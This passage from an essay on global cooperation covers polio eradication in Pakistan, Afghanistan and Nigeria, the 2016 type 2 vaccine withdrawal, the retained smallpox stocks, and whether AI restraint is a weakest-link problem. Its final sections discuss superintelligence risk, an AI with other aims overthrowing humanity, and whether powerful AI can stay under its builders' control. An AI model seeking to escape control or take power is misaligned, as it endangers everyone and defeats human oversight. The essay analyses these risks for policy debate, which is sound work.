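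It is hard to say how much of this the CIA caused, because rumours about the vaccine and attacks on aid workers had begun earlier. The best evidence is *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, which compares vaccination across Pakistani districts before and after the exposure. Vaccination fell most where Islamist parties had the most support. That pattern fits a loss of trust among people inclined to believe the militants, who had made the drive central to their propaganda, but it does not show that the exposure led to the bans or the killings.

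Bahadur's ban resembled a Nigerian village's refusal, but the Pakistani government could not meet his demand for an end to drone strikes. Only the US government could stop them, and it gave the strikes priority over polio in Waziristan. In 2014 the White House promised that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover, as American deans of public health had demanded. The promise may have protected later campaigns elsewhere, but it did not meet Bahadur's condition.

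The Pakistani army reopened North Waziristan with an offensive that began in June 2014, ending by force a refusal that neither money nor diplomacy had been able to end. Hundreds of thousands of people fled, and health workers vaccinated children at the roadside as families left. By 2017 the country had only eight cases, though the offensive was only part of the reason, because Pakistan also improved its campaign in other ways during those years.

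Vaccinators in Pakistan still work under threat. According to Pakistani officials, attackers have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards since the 1990s. Ahmed notes that about 60 per cent of the 400,000 polio workers are women, which matters because many families will not let an unrelated man into the house.

### Afghanistan and the closed door

The Taliban, who have governed Afghanistan since 2021, accept the polio vaccine but object to vaccinators going from house to house. In September 2026 their health ministry launched a four-day vaccination campaign for more than 12.7 million children under five, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026). They have banned house-to-house vaccination in the south of the country. They imposed a similar ban in 2018, when they were insurgents, apparently because they feared that visitors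 would gather information for air strikes.

Where the ban applies, parents have to bring their children to a mosque, clinic or other collection point. This works for families who want the vaccine and can travel easily, but it is more likely to miss newborns and the children of women who cannot leave home without a male relative. In March 2026 WHO urged the authorities to make the most of these collection points and to look for "feasible house-to-house strategies" (KabulNow, 2026). The cautious wording suggests that WHO did not expect the ban to end soon.

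In December 2026 the Taliban made access harder by barring women from vaccinating in Kabul, Herat, Balkh and Sar-e Pol provinces, according to health workers who spoke to Rukhshana Media (*Taliban ban women from polio vaccination campaigns*, 2026). The workers said the Taliban had asked the women to hand in their equipment and nominate male relatives to replace them. *Women Barred from Kabul Polio Vaccination Programme* (Rahmati, 2026) also reports that women were ordered to leave the programme in Kabul. The health ministry has not explained the decision, and nobody outside the ministry yet knows how many provinces the ban covers.

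Men who replace female vaccinators can bring the vaccine to the door but often cannot go inside to look for a baby. WHO says that the house-to-house ban and the shortage of female vaccinators helped make southern Afghanistan the main centre of polio transmission. Extending either restriction to the rest of the country risks the same result there.

This problem is harder than the one in Kano. Tests and religious endorsements can correct a false belief about a vaccine, but the Taliban's restrictions follow from how they want to govern. Outsiders would have to pay them to give up part of a policy on women that they have defended despite great damage to their economy, or persuade them that door-to-door vaccinators are not spies. The CIA's vaccination drive in Abbottabad makes the second task harder.

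### More cases in 2026

At its 46th meeting, on 30 September 2026, WHO's emergency committee on polio counted 99 cases of wild polio in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 29 so far in 2026, with cases rising in Afghanistan and falling in Pakistan. The 2026 count, which suggested that the world total was still falling, was already out of date, because Xinhua had reported 32 cases in Afghanistan alone a week before the meeting. WHO did not publish the committee's statement until 13 November, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, official British advice for travellers.

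| Wild polio cases | Afghanistan | Pakistan | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026, as counted by the committee | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| 2026, as reported in late October | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| 2026, as reported by 1 December | 50 | 11 | 61 |

The late October total comes from The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). In the last row, the Afghanistan figure comes from Rukhshana Media and the Pakistan figure from Herriman (2026), *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*. Xinhua reported a twelfth Pakistani case soon afterwards. In July, when Afghanistan had reported seven cases and Pakistan three, WHO officials spoke of a historic opportunity. By early December there had been more cases worldwide than in all of 2025, four-fifths of them in Afghanistan. Much of the increase since July reflects the season, because polio spreads most in the warmer months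 and laboratories take weeks to confirm a case.

Pakistan's decline in polio cases is real but depends partly on Afghanistan. Of Pakistan's first ten cases in 2026, eight were in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and two in Sindh, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). Herriman (2026), in *Polio*, reports that the virus in all three cases then known in the province's Khyber district had genetic links to Afghanistan. Afghan officials blame their own increase on refugees returning from Pakistan. Both accounts may be right, because families cross the border in both directions and the virus travels with them, so the two governments try to hold their vaccination campaigns at the same time.

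### What outside pressure has achieved

Without the power to punish, WHO can still embarrass a government that blocks vaccination, declare an emergency and recommend rules for travellers.

Embarrassment seems to have pushed Nigeria's federal government to do more against polio. When President Goodluck Jonathan set up a polio task force in 2012, he said that his audience was "as embarrassed as me" whenever newspapers mentioned polio. He had already announced $60 million for the campaign at a Commonwealth meeting, and state governors competed for prizes of $500,000 for good vaccination coverage. Polio had not been an issue in his election, so voters were probably not the reason. But a president has an incentive to say such things in front of donors. There is also stronger evidence that embarrassment increased the government's effort than that it reduced cases, which had already fallen sharply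 before Jonathan took office.

Embarrassment works only on leaders who care what their critics think. Kano's government kept its polio vaccination ban through months of criticism, and the Taliban have accepted isolation rather than change their policy on women.

On 5 May 2014, WHO's director-general declared the international spread of polio a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, the rules that WHO's members have agreed for diseases that cross borders. A committee reviews the emergency about every three months, and GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status* records another extension in May 2026. The declaration lets the director-general issue recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

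Pakistan's cases fell steeply after 2014, but the army entered North Waziristan that same year, so the fall is weak evidence that the emergency declaration worked. The regular reviews at least require affected governments to report their actions. After twelve years, though, the word "emergency" hardly alarms anyone, and the declaration has not secured house-to-house vaccination in southern Afghanistan.

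WHO recommends that countries where wild polio is spreading make sure residents and long-term visitors get a dose of polio vaccine between four weeks and twelve months before they travel abroad, and carry a certificate to prove it. Some countries ask arriving travellers for the certificate, according to TravelHealthPro.

A recent dose makes a traveller less likely to carry the virus, so the rules probably prevent some importations, but not all. Virus from Pakistan reached Malawi by 2021 and Mozambique in 2022, and virus related to Afghan strains turned up in Hamburg in 2025. This is far less than the spread from Nigeria to 20 countries between 2002 and 2006, but there was also much less polio to export, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. The rules are also hard to enforce on the long land border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, where they would matter most.

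The rules are a weak incentive. In the model by Klepac and colleagues, a threat to restrict travel could hold an agreement together because it hurt the country that stayed out. The polio rules instead burden individual travellers, who can comply by getting a free or cheap dose of vaccine, so a Taliban official who forbids house-to-house visits in Kandahar loses nothing. Harsher restrictions might put pressure on him, but they would mostly hurt people who have no influence over him, and they could encourage governments to hide cases, as some did with smallpox.

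### Whether to settle for control

*Is Polio Eradication Realistic?* (2006), by Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner, concluded that polio was the wrong disease to eradicate. Arita and Fenner had been leaders of the smallpox campaign. The paper proposed effective control instead, with countries keeping polio at a low level through their ordinary vaccination services.

Events since then have strengthened part of their argument. Because polio can spread without symptoms, the eradication campaign has to reach children almost everywhere, and some of the people who control access to them do not want what donors can offer. A programme that aimed only to control polio could accept a few districts that vaccinators cannot enter. It would also give villages and militants less leverage and let health workers spend more time on diseases that kill more children.

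GPEI's leaders reply that eradication is possible and that giving up would cost more than finishing. Ahmed reports that Hanan Balkhy, WHO's regional director, said during a visit to Pakistan in July 2026 that the cost of failure would far outweigh the investment needed to finish. GPEI's oversight board said Pakistan's progress showed that eradication was achievable if the campaign kept up its momentum. Thompson's 2007 comparison, described earlier, supports their claim about cost.

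The argument from Pakistan is weaker than the argument from cost. Eradication is a weakest-link problem, so progress in Pakistan cannot show that it is achievable while the virus is spreading in Afghanistan, and Balkhy herself described the two countries as a single epidemiological block. The Nigerian boycott, however, shows the danger of settling for control. A one-year interruption in a poorly vaccinated area helped to reinfect countries as far away as Indonesia. Giving up on eradication would leave more such areas, and the ordinary health services that Arita and his co-authors wanted to rely on are weakest where polio survives.

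If vaccinators can enter homes in southern Afghanistan within a few years, finishing eradication is the better choice, because every country could eventually save on vaccination. If they cannot, the campaign will keep paying for very tight control without earning that saving, a policy Barrett and Hoel found was not worth its cost. The outcome depends mainly on what the Taliban will allow, not on the supply of vaccine or money, and their reported ban on female vaccinators makes the second outcome more likely.

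## Keeping a disease at zero after eradication

Most of the saving from eradication comes when countries stop vaccinating, but stopping also leaves their people unprotected if the virus returns. In *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame*, Barrett warns that countries may have to accept a great risk to get this saving. Much of the risk with polio comes from the oral vaccine, which contains live virus, and part of the risk with smallpox comes from samples of the virus that the United States and Russia still keep.

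### A vaccine that can start outbreaks

A child who swallows the oral polio vaccine sheds weakened virus, which can infect other people. The virus usually dies out, but where few people are immune it can keep spreading until it regains the ability to paralyse, and it is then called vaccine-derived poliovirus. Before 2016 the oral vaccine also paralysed some 200 to 400 people a year without causing an outbreak.

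The alternative is an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot start an outbreak. *Vaccination strategies against wild poliomyelitis in polio free settings* (Auzenbergs 2025) explains that this vaccine prevents paralysis but not infection, so the virus can still spread among vaccinated people. This happened in Egypt, where more than 95 per cent of children receive their routine vaccines. Sewage samples repeatedly contained vaccine-derived virus for about two years between 2020 and 2022. The killed vaccine protected Egyptian children, none of whom was paralysed, but the virus could still have spread to other countries.

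### The choice each country faces

In *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* (2010), Barrett considers the choice each country faces once wild polio is gone. It can continue with the live vaccine, use the killed vaccine, or stop vaccinating. Only stopping yields the dividend from eradication, but the risk of stopping depends on what other countries do. Barrett therefore treats the decision as a game and looks for policies and institutions that could lead countries to stop together.

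Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. A country loses 2 units a year if it uses the live vaccine, counting both the vaccine's price and the paralysis it causes, and 3 if it uses the killed vaccine. A country that stops vaccinating spends nothing on vaccine but bears the expected loss from an outbreak.

| Choice | Yearly cost if all others have stopped | Yearly cost if any other country uses live vaccine |
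|---|---|---|
| Live vaccine | 2 | 2 |
| Killed vaccine | 3 | 3 |
| No vaccine | 1 | 5 |

A country's cheapest choice is to stop using live vaccine if every other country has stopped, and to use it if any other country still does. The example is therefore a coordination game with two equilibria, and the better one requires every country to give up live vaccine.

Stopping vaccination is an equilibrium only while each country's cost from the remaining risk, here 1, is lower than the cost of the least costly vaccine. If one government puts its own risk at 2.5, perhaps because its clinics would take months to notice an outbreak, it will keep using live vaccine after everyone else has stopped. This raises the other countries' cost of going unvaccinated to 5, so they resume vaccinating. A rich country that cares more about vaccine-caused paralysis might put the cost of live vaccine at 4 and choose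 the killed vaccine instead. It would forgo the dividend but would not endanger countries that had stopped.

In this example, a common stopping date would assure each country that its neighbours were stopping too. An emergency stockpile of vaccine would lower the remaining risk. A cheaper killed vaccine would give the nervous government an alternative that does not threaten others, and that government would switch if the price fell below 2. Manufacturers could also stop selling live vaccine, so that no government could keep using it. The polio campaign tried all four measures in 2016.

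### How 155 countries changed vaccines in two weeks

Poliovirus has three types, and the standard oral vaccine contained all of them. Wild type 2 had not appeared since 1999, but the type 2 component of the vaccine was causing more than 90 per cent of vaccine-derived polio cases. GPEI decided to remove that component first and keep types 1 and 3 in the vaccine until it had eradicated wild polio.

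WHO (2015) made the withdrawal conditional on six months without any persistent outbreak of type 2 vaccine-derived virus. Its advisers told countries to plan firmly for April 2016 but reserved the right to postpone. The 155 countries and territories that used the oral vaccine changed over within about two weeks. GPEI (2024) lists only Egypt as late, because it delayed the change until May during work to control an outbreak.

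UN agencies also had to close a large vaccine market without leaving countries short of vaccine before the closing date or manufacturers with unsold stock after it. *Managing the Planned Cessation of a Global Supply Market* (Rubin, Ottosen and colleagues, 2017) concludes that such a closure can work for both countries and manufacturers if planners involve manufacturers early.

The withdrawal solved the coordination problem without threats to make any country take part. But it was an easier test than ending all polio vaccination will be, because governments replaced one oral vaccine with another and kept their protection against types 1 and 3. They also received help to introduce the killed vaccine, which covers all three types.

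### Why type 2 came back

GPEI commissioned a review of the withdrawal from two polio specialists, with funding from the CDC. Their report, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), concluded that the withdrawal had failed. (tOPV is the old three-type vaccine and bOPV is its two-type replacement.) Type 2 vaccine-derived virus paralysed 318 people in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016, and more than 3,300 children in 43 countries in the eight years after the withdrawal.

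| Twelve months from May | Type 2 vaccine-derived cases | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 84 | 7 |
| 2019 | 544 | 21 |
| 2020 | more than 1,000 | 24 |
| 2021 | 758 | 20 |
| 2022 | 601 | 20 |

GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to these outbreaks, almost as much as the whole smallpox campaign would cost at today's prices. Only about one type 2 infection in 2,000 causes paralysis, so 3,300 cases of paralysis imply more than six million infections. An outbreak can therefore infect thousands of people before it paralyses anyone.

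Some of the outbreaks had begun before the withdrawal, when type 2 virus was spreading undetected in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines. The six months that appeared free of persistent outbreaks therefore partly reflected a failure to detect them. WHO required every country using the oral vaccine to add at least one dose of killed vaccine, but GPEI went ahead with the withdrawal after securing only about half of the killed vaccine it needed. Twenty countries that seemed to be at low risk had to wait for their supply. Angola, which had been given low priority, later had 141 cases.

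Several countries still had stocks of the old vaccine three months after its withdrawal, when they should already have destroyed them, and leftover vials may have started at least one outbreak. *Reflections on Modeling Poliovirus Transmission and the Polio Eradication Endgame* (2020) also notes that vaccine contaminated with type 2 reached users in India. A government that complies in good faith can still endanger its neighbours if it fails to check a warehouse or factory.

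These lapses mattered less than the failure to stop outbreaks once they had started. Planners had expected about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after, and the number that came from the old vaccine was close to their forecast. Pakistan and Syria ended their early outbreaks quickly with large, repeated vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. One strain that emerged in Nigeria in 2020 caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries.

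To stop type 2 from spreading, health workers had to use live type 2 vaccine, which could start new outbreaks wherever they reached too few children. Of the 26 type 2 strains found in the Congo since the withdrawal, 22 descended from vaccine used in that country. Meanwhile, more and more children were growing up without the immunity that the old vaccine had given older ones, so each escaped strain could infect more people.

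GPEI first planned an emergency stockpile of 750 million doses but settled for 519 million. Outbreaks used these up faster than expected, and GPEI could not quickly buy more because the rules for containing type 2 had led manufacturers to stop making the vaccine. By mid-2017 GPEI had halved both the recommended number of vaccination rounds and the number of people each should cover. Smaller campaigns saved vaccine but let the virus spread outside the areas they covered. In the year from May 2019, 42 per cent of detections were in areas that recent campaigns in the same country had left out.

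Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens had warned of this in *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (2017), about a year after the withdrawal. In their model, a timid response to outbreaks carried a high risk of losing control and having to restart the live vaccine. But the containment rules had made it hard to bring back the old three-type vaccine. Closing the market, which kept countries from defecting, also kept GPEI from changing course.

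A more genetically stable type 2 polio vaccine became available in 2021, after some countries had delayed their outbreak responses to wait for it. By May 2024, health workers had given roughly a billion doses, and the vaccine had produced at least 15 new strains, which caused 94 cases. It therefore appears much safer than the old vaccine, but it still needs good coverage to stop an outbreak.

### How bad a failure it was

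An April 2024 draft of the review called the withdrawal an "unqualified failure" and blamed the "inability or unwillingness" of GPEI's leaders to recognise and correct the problem. In the final version, Molodecky and Sutter dropped "unqualified" and "unwillingness". They still criticised GPEI for not defining success or failure in advance. They argue that a formal review after two or three years could have corrected the response before the virus became established in so many places.

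Their comparison of cases before and after 2016 shows a tenfold increase, but this overstates the harm done by the withdrawal because it leaves out the people whom the old vaccine would have paralysed directly. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 per cent of such cases to type 2, which would be some 75 to 150 a year. Over eight years, keeping type 2 in the vaccine might have caused 600 to 1,200 cases directly and, at the earlier rate, another 400 through outbreaks. On this rough estimate, the withdrawal led to two or three times as many cases as keeping type 2 would have. Even this may overstate the harm, because GPEI was cutting back preventive campaigns and outbreaks would probably have increased anyway.

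GPEI acknowledges shortcomings but defends the original decision as the best available on the evidence. Cases fell by about 60 per cent between 2020 and 2023, and *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports a further decline in Africa this year. GPEI aims to stop type 2 outbreaks by 2028. This is possible but looks optimistic given its missed deadlines and the 26 per cent cut to its 2026 outbreak budget.

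Withdrawing the remaining live vaccine will be riskier, because type 1 paralyses ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does. Molodecky and Sutter would withdraw it only after wild polio has been eradicated and persistent vaccine-derived outbreaks of every type have ended. In 2024 they thought this would take at least five years of maximal effort.

They also suggest letting low-risk regions stop using live vaccine first, beginning with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific and ending with Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean. GPEI could then learn from mistakes while they were still small. But regions would lose the assurance of a common date, since the first would stop while others were still using live vaccine. In the example above, the first regions would then need to keep using killed vaccine or face the higher risk.

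Using the killed vaccine would also delay the dividend from ending polio vaccination. WHO's advisers have recommended at least two doses for every child for at least ten years after the last live vaccine is withdrawn. *Polio endgame risks and the possibility of restarting the use of oral poliovirus vaccine* (2018) argues that the advisers ignored the cost, and predicts that some governments will reconsider. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a ten-year delay would reduce the dividend from the $50 billion implied by Barrett's figures to about $37 billion. Eradication would still be worthwhile, but many countries could spend the decade paying for a more expensive vaccine than the one they use now.

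### The smallpox virus that two states kept

Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox without these complications, because smallpox vaccine does not contain the smallpox virus. The remaining danger came from virus samples in laboratories, as the Birmingham outbreak of 1978 had shown. WHO persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to one of two authorised stores, the CDC in Atlanta or a research institute in Moscow. South Africa, the last country with declared samples besides the United States and the Soviet Union, destroyed its samples in 1983. Russia moved its collection to a state laboratory in Siberia in 1994.

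The World Health Assembly has been discussing what to do with the two remaining stocks since 1986.

| Year | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Recommended destroying the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Allowed the two states to keep them until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Extended the permission for research, without a new date |
| 2007 | Asked for a major review of the research in 2010 |
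| 2011 | Reaffirmed its earlier decisions and put off discussing a date until 2014 |
| 2014 | Set no date |
| 2024 | Had the stocks on its agenda again |

The resolution of May 2002 made the temporary delay in destroying the smallpox virus open-ended. The next major review led to a dispute in 2011. The United States and Russia proposed waiting another five years, while Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed. After two days of heated debate, according to KFF, the Assembly settled on a three-year delay, and the United States and Russia kept the virus.

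The United States and Russia can keep their smallpox virus stocks until they agree to destroy them, so every postponement of the decision favours them. In 1966 a majority of the World Health Assembly could make reluctant rich countries pay for smallpox eradication, because WHO's dues were binding. The Assembly's resolutions on the stocks are not binding, and nobody has found a way to make the two states comply.

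By 2024 the discussion had shifted towards oversight. Members of WHO's Executive Board asked for continued information about the virus and regular inspections of both laboratories, according to the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists that follows the Assembly. Inspections can reduce the risk of an accident, but they don't resolve whether the virus should be kept.

### Whether to destroy it

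Those who want the virus destroyed argue that an accident or theft at either store could release a disease to which most people now have no immunity, since routine vaccination ended more than forty years ago. They also argue that destruction would complete the bargain of eradication, because countries that gave up the disease would no longer have to trust two governments to guard the virus.

Those who want to keep the live virus argue that scientists need it to develop better vaccines, treatments and tests in case smallpox returns from another source. Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology* supports further work on these defences and warns that advances in biotechnology could let people outside the two laboratories bring the disease back. Two of its authors sat on an American committee that reviewed this research, so they know the subject well but have a stake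 in the committee's conclusions.

The warning makes destroying the virus less valuable, because destruction would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good. The warning is weaker as an argument for keeping the virus. The threat of smallpox from another source justifies having vaccines and treatments ready, but whether improving them still requires live virus is a separate scientific question. After decades of "temporary" research, the states that hold the virus should have to show that it does.

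Hidden samples of smallpox are harder to rule out than hidden cases. Two years of searching could show that the disease had stopped spreading, but a frozen sample infects nobody, so it produces no cases for searchers to find. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on a US government campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. If the US government could overlook samples on its own property, an inspector could hardly certify that Russia, or any other state, had none.

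### What the Soviet Union did with smallpox

Distrust of Moscow stems from the Soviet era, when the country was developing smallpox as a weapon while supplying most of the vaccine for the eradication campaign. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union continued the work after joining it. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the country's biological weapons work had continued in breach of the treaty.

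Much of the detail comes from Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992. In his account, military planners saw the end of vaccination as an opportunity, because a population without immunity is easier to attack. Alibek had reasons to make his story dramatic, and outsiders have never had the full access to Russian military laboratories that they would need to confirm it. But the incentive he describes is real, because the more completely other countries stop vaccinating, the more a state could gain by secretly keeping the virus.

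The Soviet Union also concealed an outbreak in 1971, when smallpox infected ten people in Aralsk, a port in Kazakhstan, and killed three. It did not report the outbreak to WHO, which was then pressing much poorer governments to report every case. The details became public only in 2002. A former Soviet general attributed the outbreak to a weapons test, but other explanations are possible.

None of this stopped the eradication of smallpox, but a secret stock matters far more now that people are no longer immune. Neither the United States nor Russia can be sure that destroying its own samples would lead the other to destroy all of its samples.

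India, Bangladesh and Ethiopia let searchers into their villages until smallpox was gone, but the two strongest states in the campaign, the United States and Russia, still have the virus. The poorer countries had outside help in getting rid of a disease that was killing their own people. The United States and Russia would have to destroy samples they consider useful, without payment or any way to check on each other. Britain and the Netherlands gave up their samples, but they were allies of the United States and knew that it would keep its own.

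## Whether the least restrained country sets the risk from AI

Smallpox eradication needed every country with the disease to take part. Whether AI restraint also needs every country that could build a dangerous system depends on what such a system could do. The more countries and companies are able to build one, the harder it would be to get them all to take part.

### How different kinds of safety work add up

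In 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called AI safety a global public good because the risks are global, as Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. That label does not show how much damage one uncooperative country could do, because global public goods such as a stable climate and the end of a disease depend on individual countries in very different ways.

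*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts safety work by how contributions combine. It treats common standards for testing AI systems as the sum of everyone's contributions, so they need broad participation. A new method of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified, would be a best-shot good, because everyone could use it once somebody had found it. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link goods, needed wherever people develop or use AI. The paper argues that unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, and compares this with disease surveillance, which has to cover every country.

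Some of this sorting is debatable. The paper calls for wide participation in common standards partly because developers may move to countries with weaker rules. But a developer needs only one lax country to move to, so standards look more like a weakest-link good than one that depends on countries' combined efforts. The paper also acknowledges that best-shot research, which helps people understand and control AI systems, may make those systems more capable. Sharing a discovery could therefore help a careless country build something dangerous.

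The weakest-link remedy of spreading basic safety capabilities has a bigger problem. It helps countries that are unable to do their part, but Blomquist and colleagues themselves think most of the risk may come from the handful of countries with the most expertise. They describe those countries as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government neglects safety for fear that its rivals are putting the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. Training inspectors in countries without large data centres would not change that dilemma.

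### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, make the weakest-link claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A passage quoted in *Book Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines "it" as a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any company or group anywhere builds one with methods and understanding like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

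In this argument a careful laboratory is as dangerous as a reckless one, because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If nine of ten capable countries refrain and the tenth builds one, the result is the same as if all ten had. Their colleague Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, concludes that a treaty would have to cover the whole world. He adds that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence would kill its builders, so on this view only a country that misjudged the danger would build one.

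The argument needs three assumptions about a dangerous system:

- One such system is enough to cause a global catastrophe.
- Nobody else can defend against it.
- Its effects cross borders.

The weakest-link argument also depends on superintelligence being within reach. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides this part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book into two premises, that AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data, and that no barrier will stop this growth before superintelligence. The paper notes that they argue much less fully that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, though their policy requires both claims. Even a perfect weakest-link structure would not establish either claim, since it shows only who would have to take part.

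A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the book persuasive but its thesis unproven. It lists three open questions: how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, whether an AI with other aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters for restraint because a smaller disaster before then might change governments' minds.

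### When the risk is a matter of chance

Yudkowsky and Soares treat disaster as certain once somebody builds a superintelligence. Suppose instead that each capable country has only some chance of causing a global catastrophe, written q1 for the first country, q2 for the second and so on. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of N countries causes one is:

P = (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × ... × (1 − qN)

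If any country is certain to cause a catastrophe, restraint elsewhere makes no difference, which is the strict weakest-link case. Otherwise, every country's restraint affects the total risk. In an invented example with three countries, the least restrained has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other two have 10 per cent each, which makes the total risk 43 per cent. Cutting the first country's chance by ten points lowers the total to 35 per cent, and the same cut in one of the others lowers it almost as much, to 37 per cent.

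Even if one AI system could kill everyone, the least restrained country would not necessarily set the risk alone. It would contribute the most, but when each country's chance of causing such a disaster is small, the total risk is close to the sum of those chances. Free-riding is worst when risks add up this way, so each country may prefer that others be cautious. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, that coordination can fail in this field even when everyone agrees on the problem.

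### If an assumption fails

If one system is not enough to cause a global catastrophe, the risk depends mainly on how many people build or use dangerous systems. AI-assisted cyberattacks are an example. Each attack does limited damage, so an agreement that halved the number of attackers would prevent a lot of harm even if the other half continued. Grey and Segerie also distinguish between permanent disasters and those humanity could recover from. After a recoverable disaster, countries that had refused to restrain AI could still change course.

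The sharpest disagreement is about defence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a "sizable number of actors" to be able to build powerful AI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that carefully built systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If he is right, protection works like a best-shot good, and the risk depends on who leads. A careful country that stopped alone could then make the world less safe by giving up its lead to a careless one. Amodei, whose company earns its money by building powerful AI, opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

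RogerDearnaley illustrated this reasoning with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if it builds quickly itself, 60 per cent if a rival does so instead, and 95 per cent if everyone slows down. Stopping alone would lower the chance from 80 to 60 per cent, so stopping is worthwhile only if it has at least a 57 per cent chance of persuading the others to slow down too.

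Yudkowsky and Soares would put both the 80 and the 60 close to zero, in which case there is nothing to gain from leading. A defender also needs a powerful AI that stays under the defender's control, and the two camps dispute whether anyone can build one. They therefore disagree more about how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe with current methods than about how countries affect one another.

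If the effects do not cross borders, each country mostly bears the consequences of its own choices. Blomquist and colleagues point out that many immediate safety problems, such as the reliability of infrastructure that uses AI, appear first at a local or regional level. A government that fixes them protects its own people whatever its neighbours do. Barrett classifies this as a case in which every country acts alone and needs no treaty.

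| What a dangerous system can do | What the risk depends on | What a country gains by refraining while others build |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to cause a global catastrophe | Whether anyone builds it | Nothing except delay |
| It may cause a global catastrophe | All the builders' chances, roughly added up | A lower total risk |
| It does limited damage across borders | How many build or use such systems | Less total damage |
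| A stronger and safer system can stop it | Who leads | Possibly a higher risk, if it gives up the lead |
| It does damage only at home | Each country's own rules | Protection for its own people |

Delay deserves separate treatment, because it has some value even in the strict case. The date of the first superintelligence is the earliest date on which any country builds one:

T = min(t1, ..., tN)

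Suppose the leading country would build dangerous AI in 24 months, the second in 27 and the third in 36. The world gains three months if only the leader stops, and twelve if the top two stop. The gain could be larger if the followers had been learning from the leader's work. Countries that refrain therefore gain time until the next country builds it, and researchers could use that time to make AI safer. By contrast, a group of countries that eliminated smallpox and then waited for the rest had to keep paying the full cost of vaccination.

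### Few builders today

A country without the means to build a dangerous AI system refrains from building one by default. Poor countries are therefore very unlikely to be the weak links in AI restraint, although they were likely ones in the smallpox campaign.

The computing needed to develop advanced AI is extremely expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a listing by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That is about five times what the whole smallpox campaign would cost at today's prices, and nearly half of what the polio campaign has raised in forty years. A one-gigawatt AI data centre typically costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Few companies can spend this much, and the leading ones are in the United States and China.

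Universal membership may therefore matter much less for AI than it did for smallpox. An agreement between two governments could cover most of the developers now able to build the most capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, although its members would also act to prevent development elsewhere.

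Other countries can still matter as hosts or suppliers. A developer restricted by its own government could look for a country with cheap electricity and no restrictions, and a rich country without a leading AI company could buy chips and hire engineers. The supply of chips is easier to monitor than the spread of a virus. Scher estimates that about three factories make the central component of the most advanced AI chips, though he calls the number speculative. The countries with those factories could prevent others from developing advanced AI, a kind of control that no country had over smallpox.

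Counting countries can also mislead, because companies make most of the decisions about AI. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a law binds them all, each company decides separately how much restraint to exercise, and the least restrained matters as much to the rest of the world as a careless foreign country would. The state of Kano similarly acted separately from the rest of Nigeria during polio eradication. If a government can bind its companies, they count as one participant instead of several.

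### Why there may be more tomorrow

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. If a dangerous use of AI cost $1 million today and its price fell at the same rate, it would cost about $6,000 in two years.

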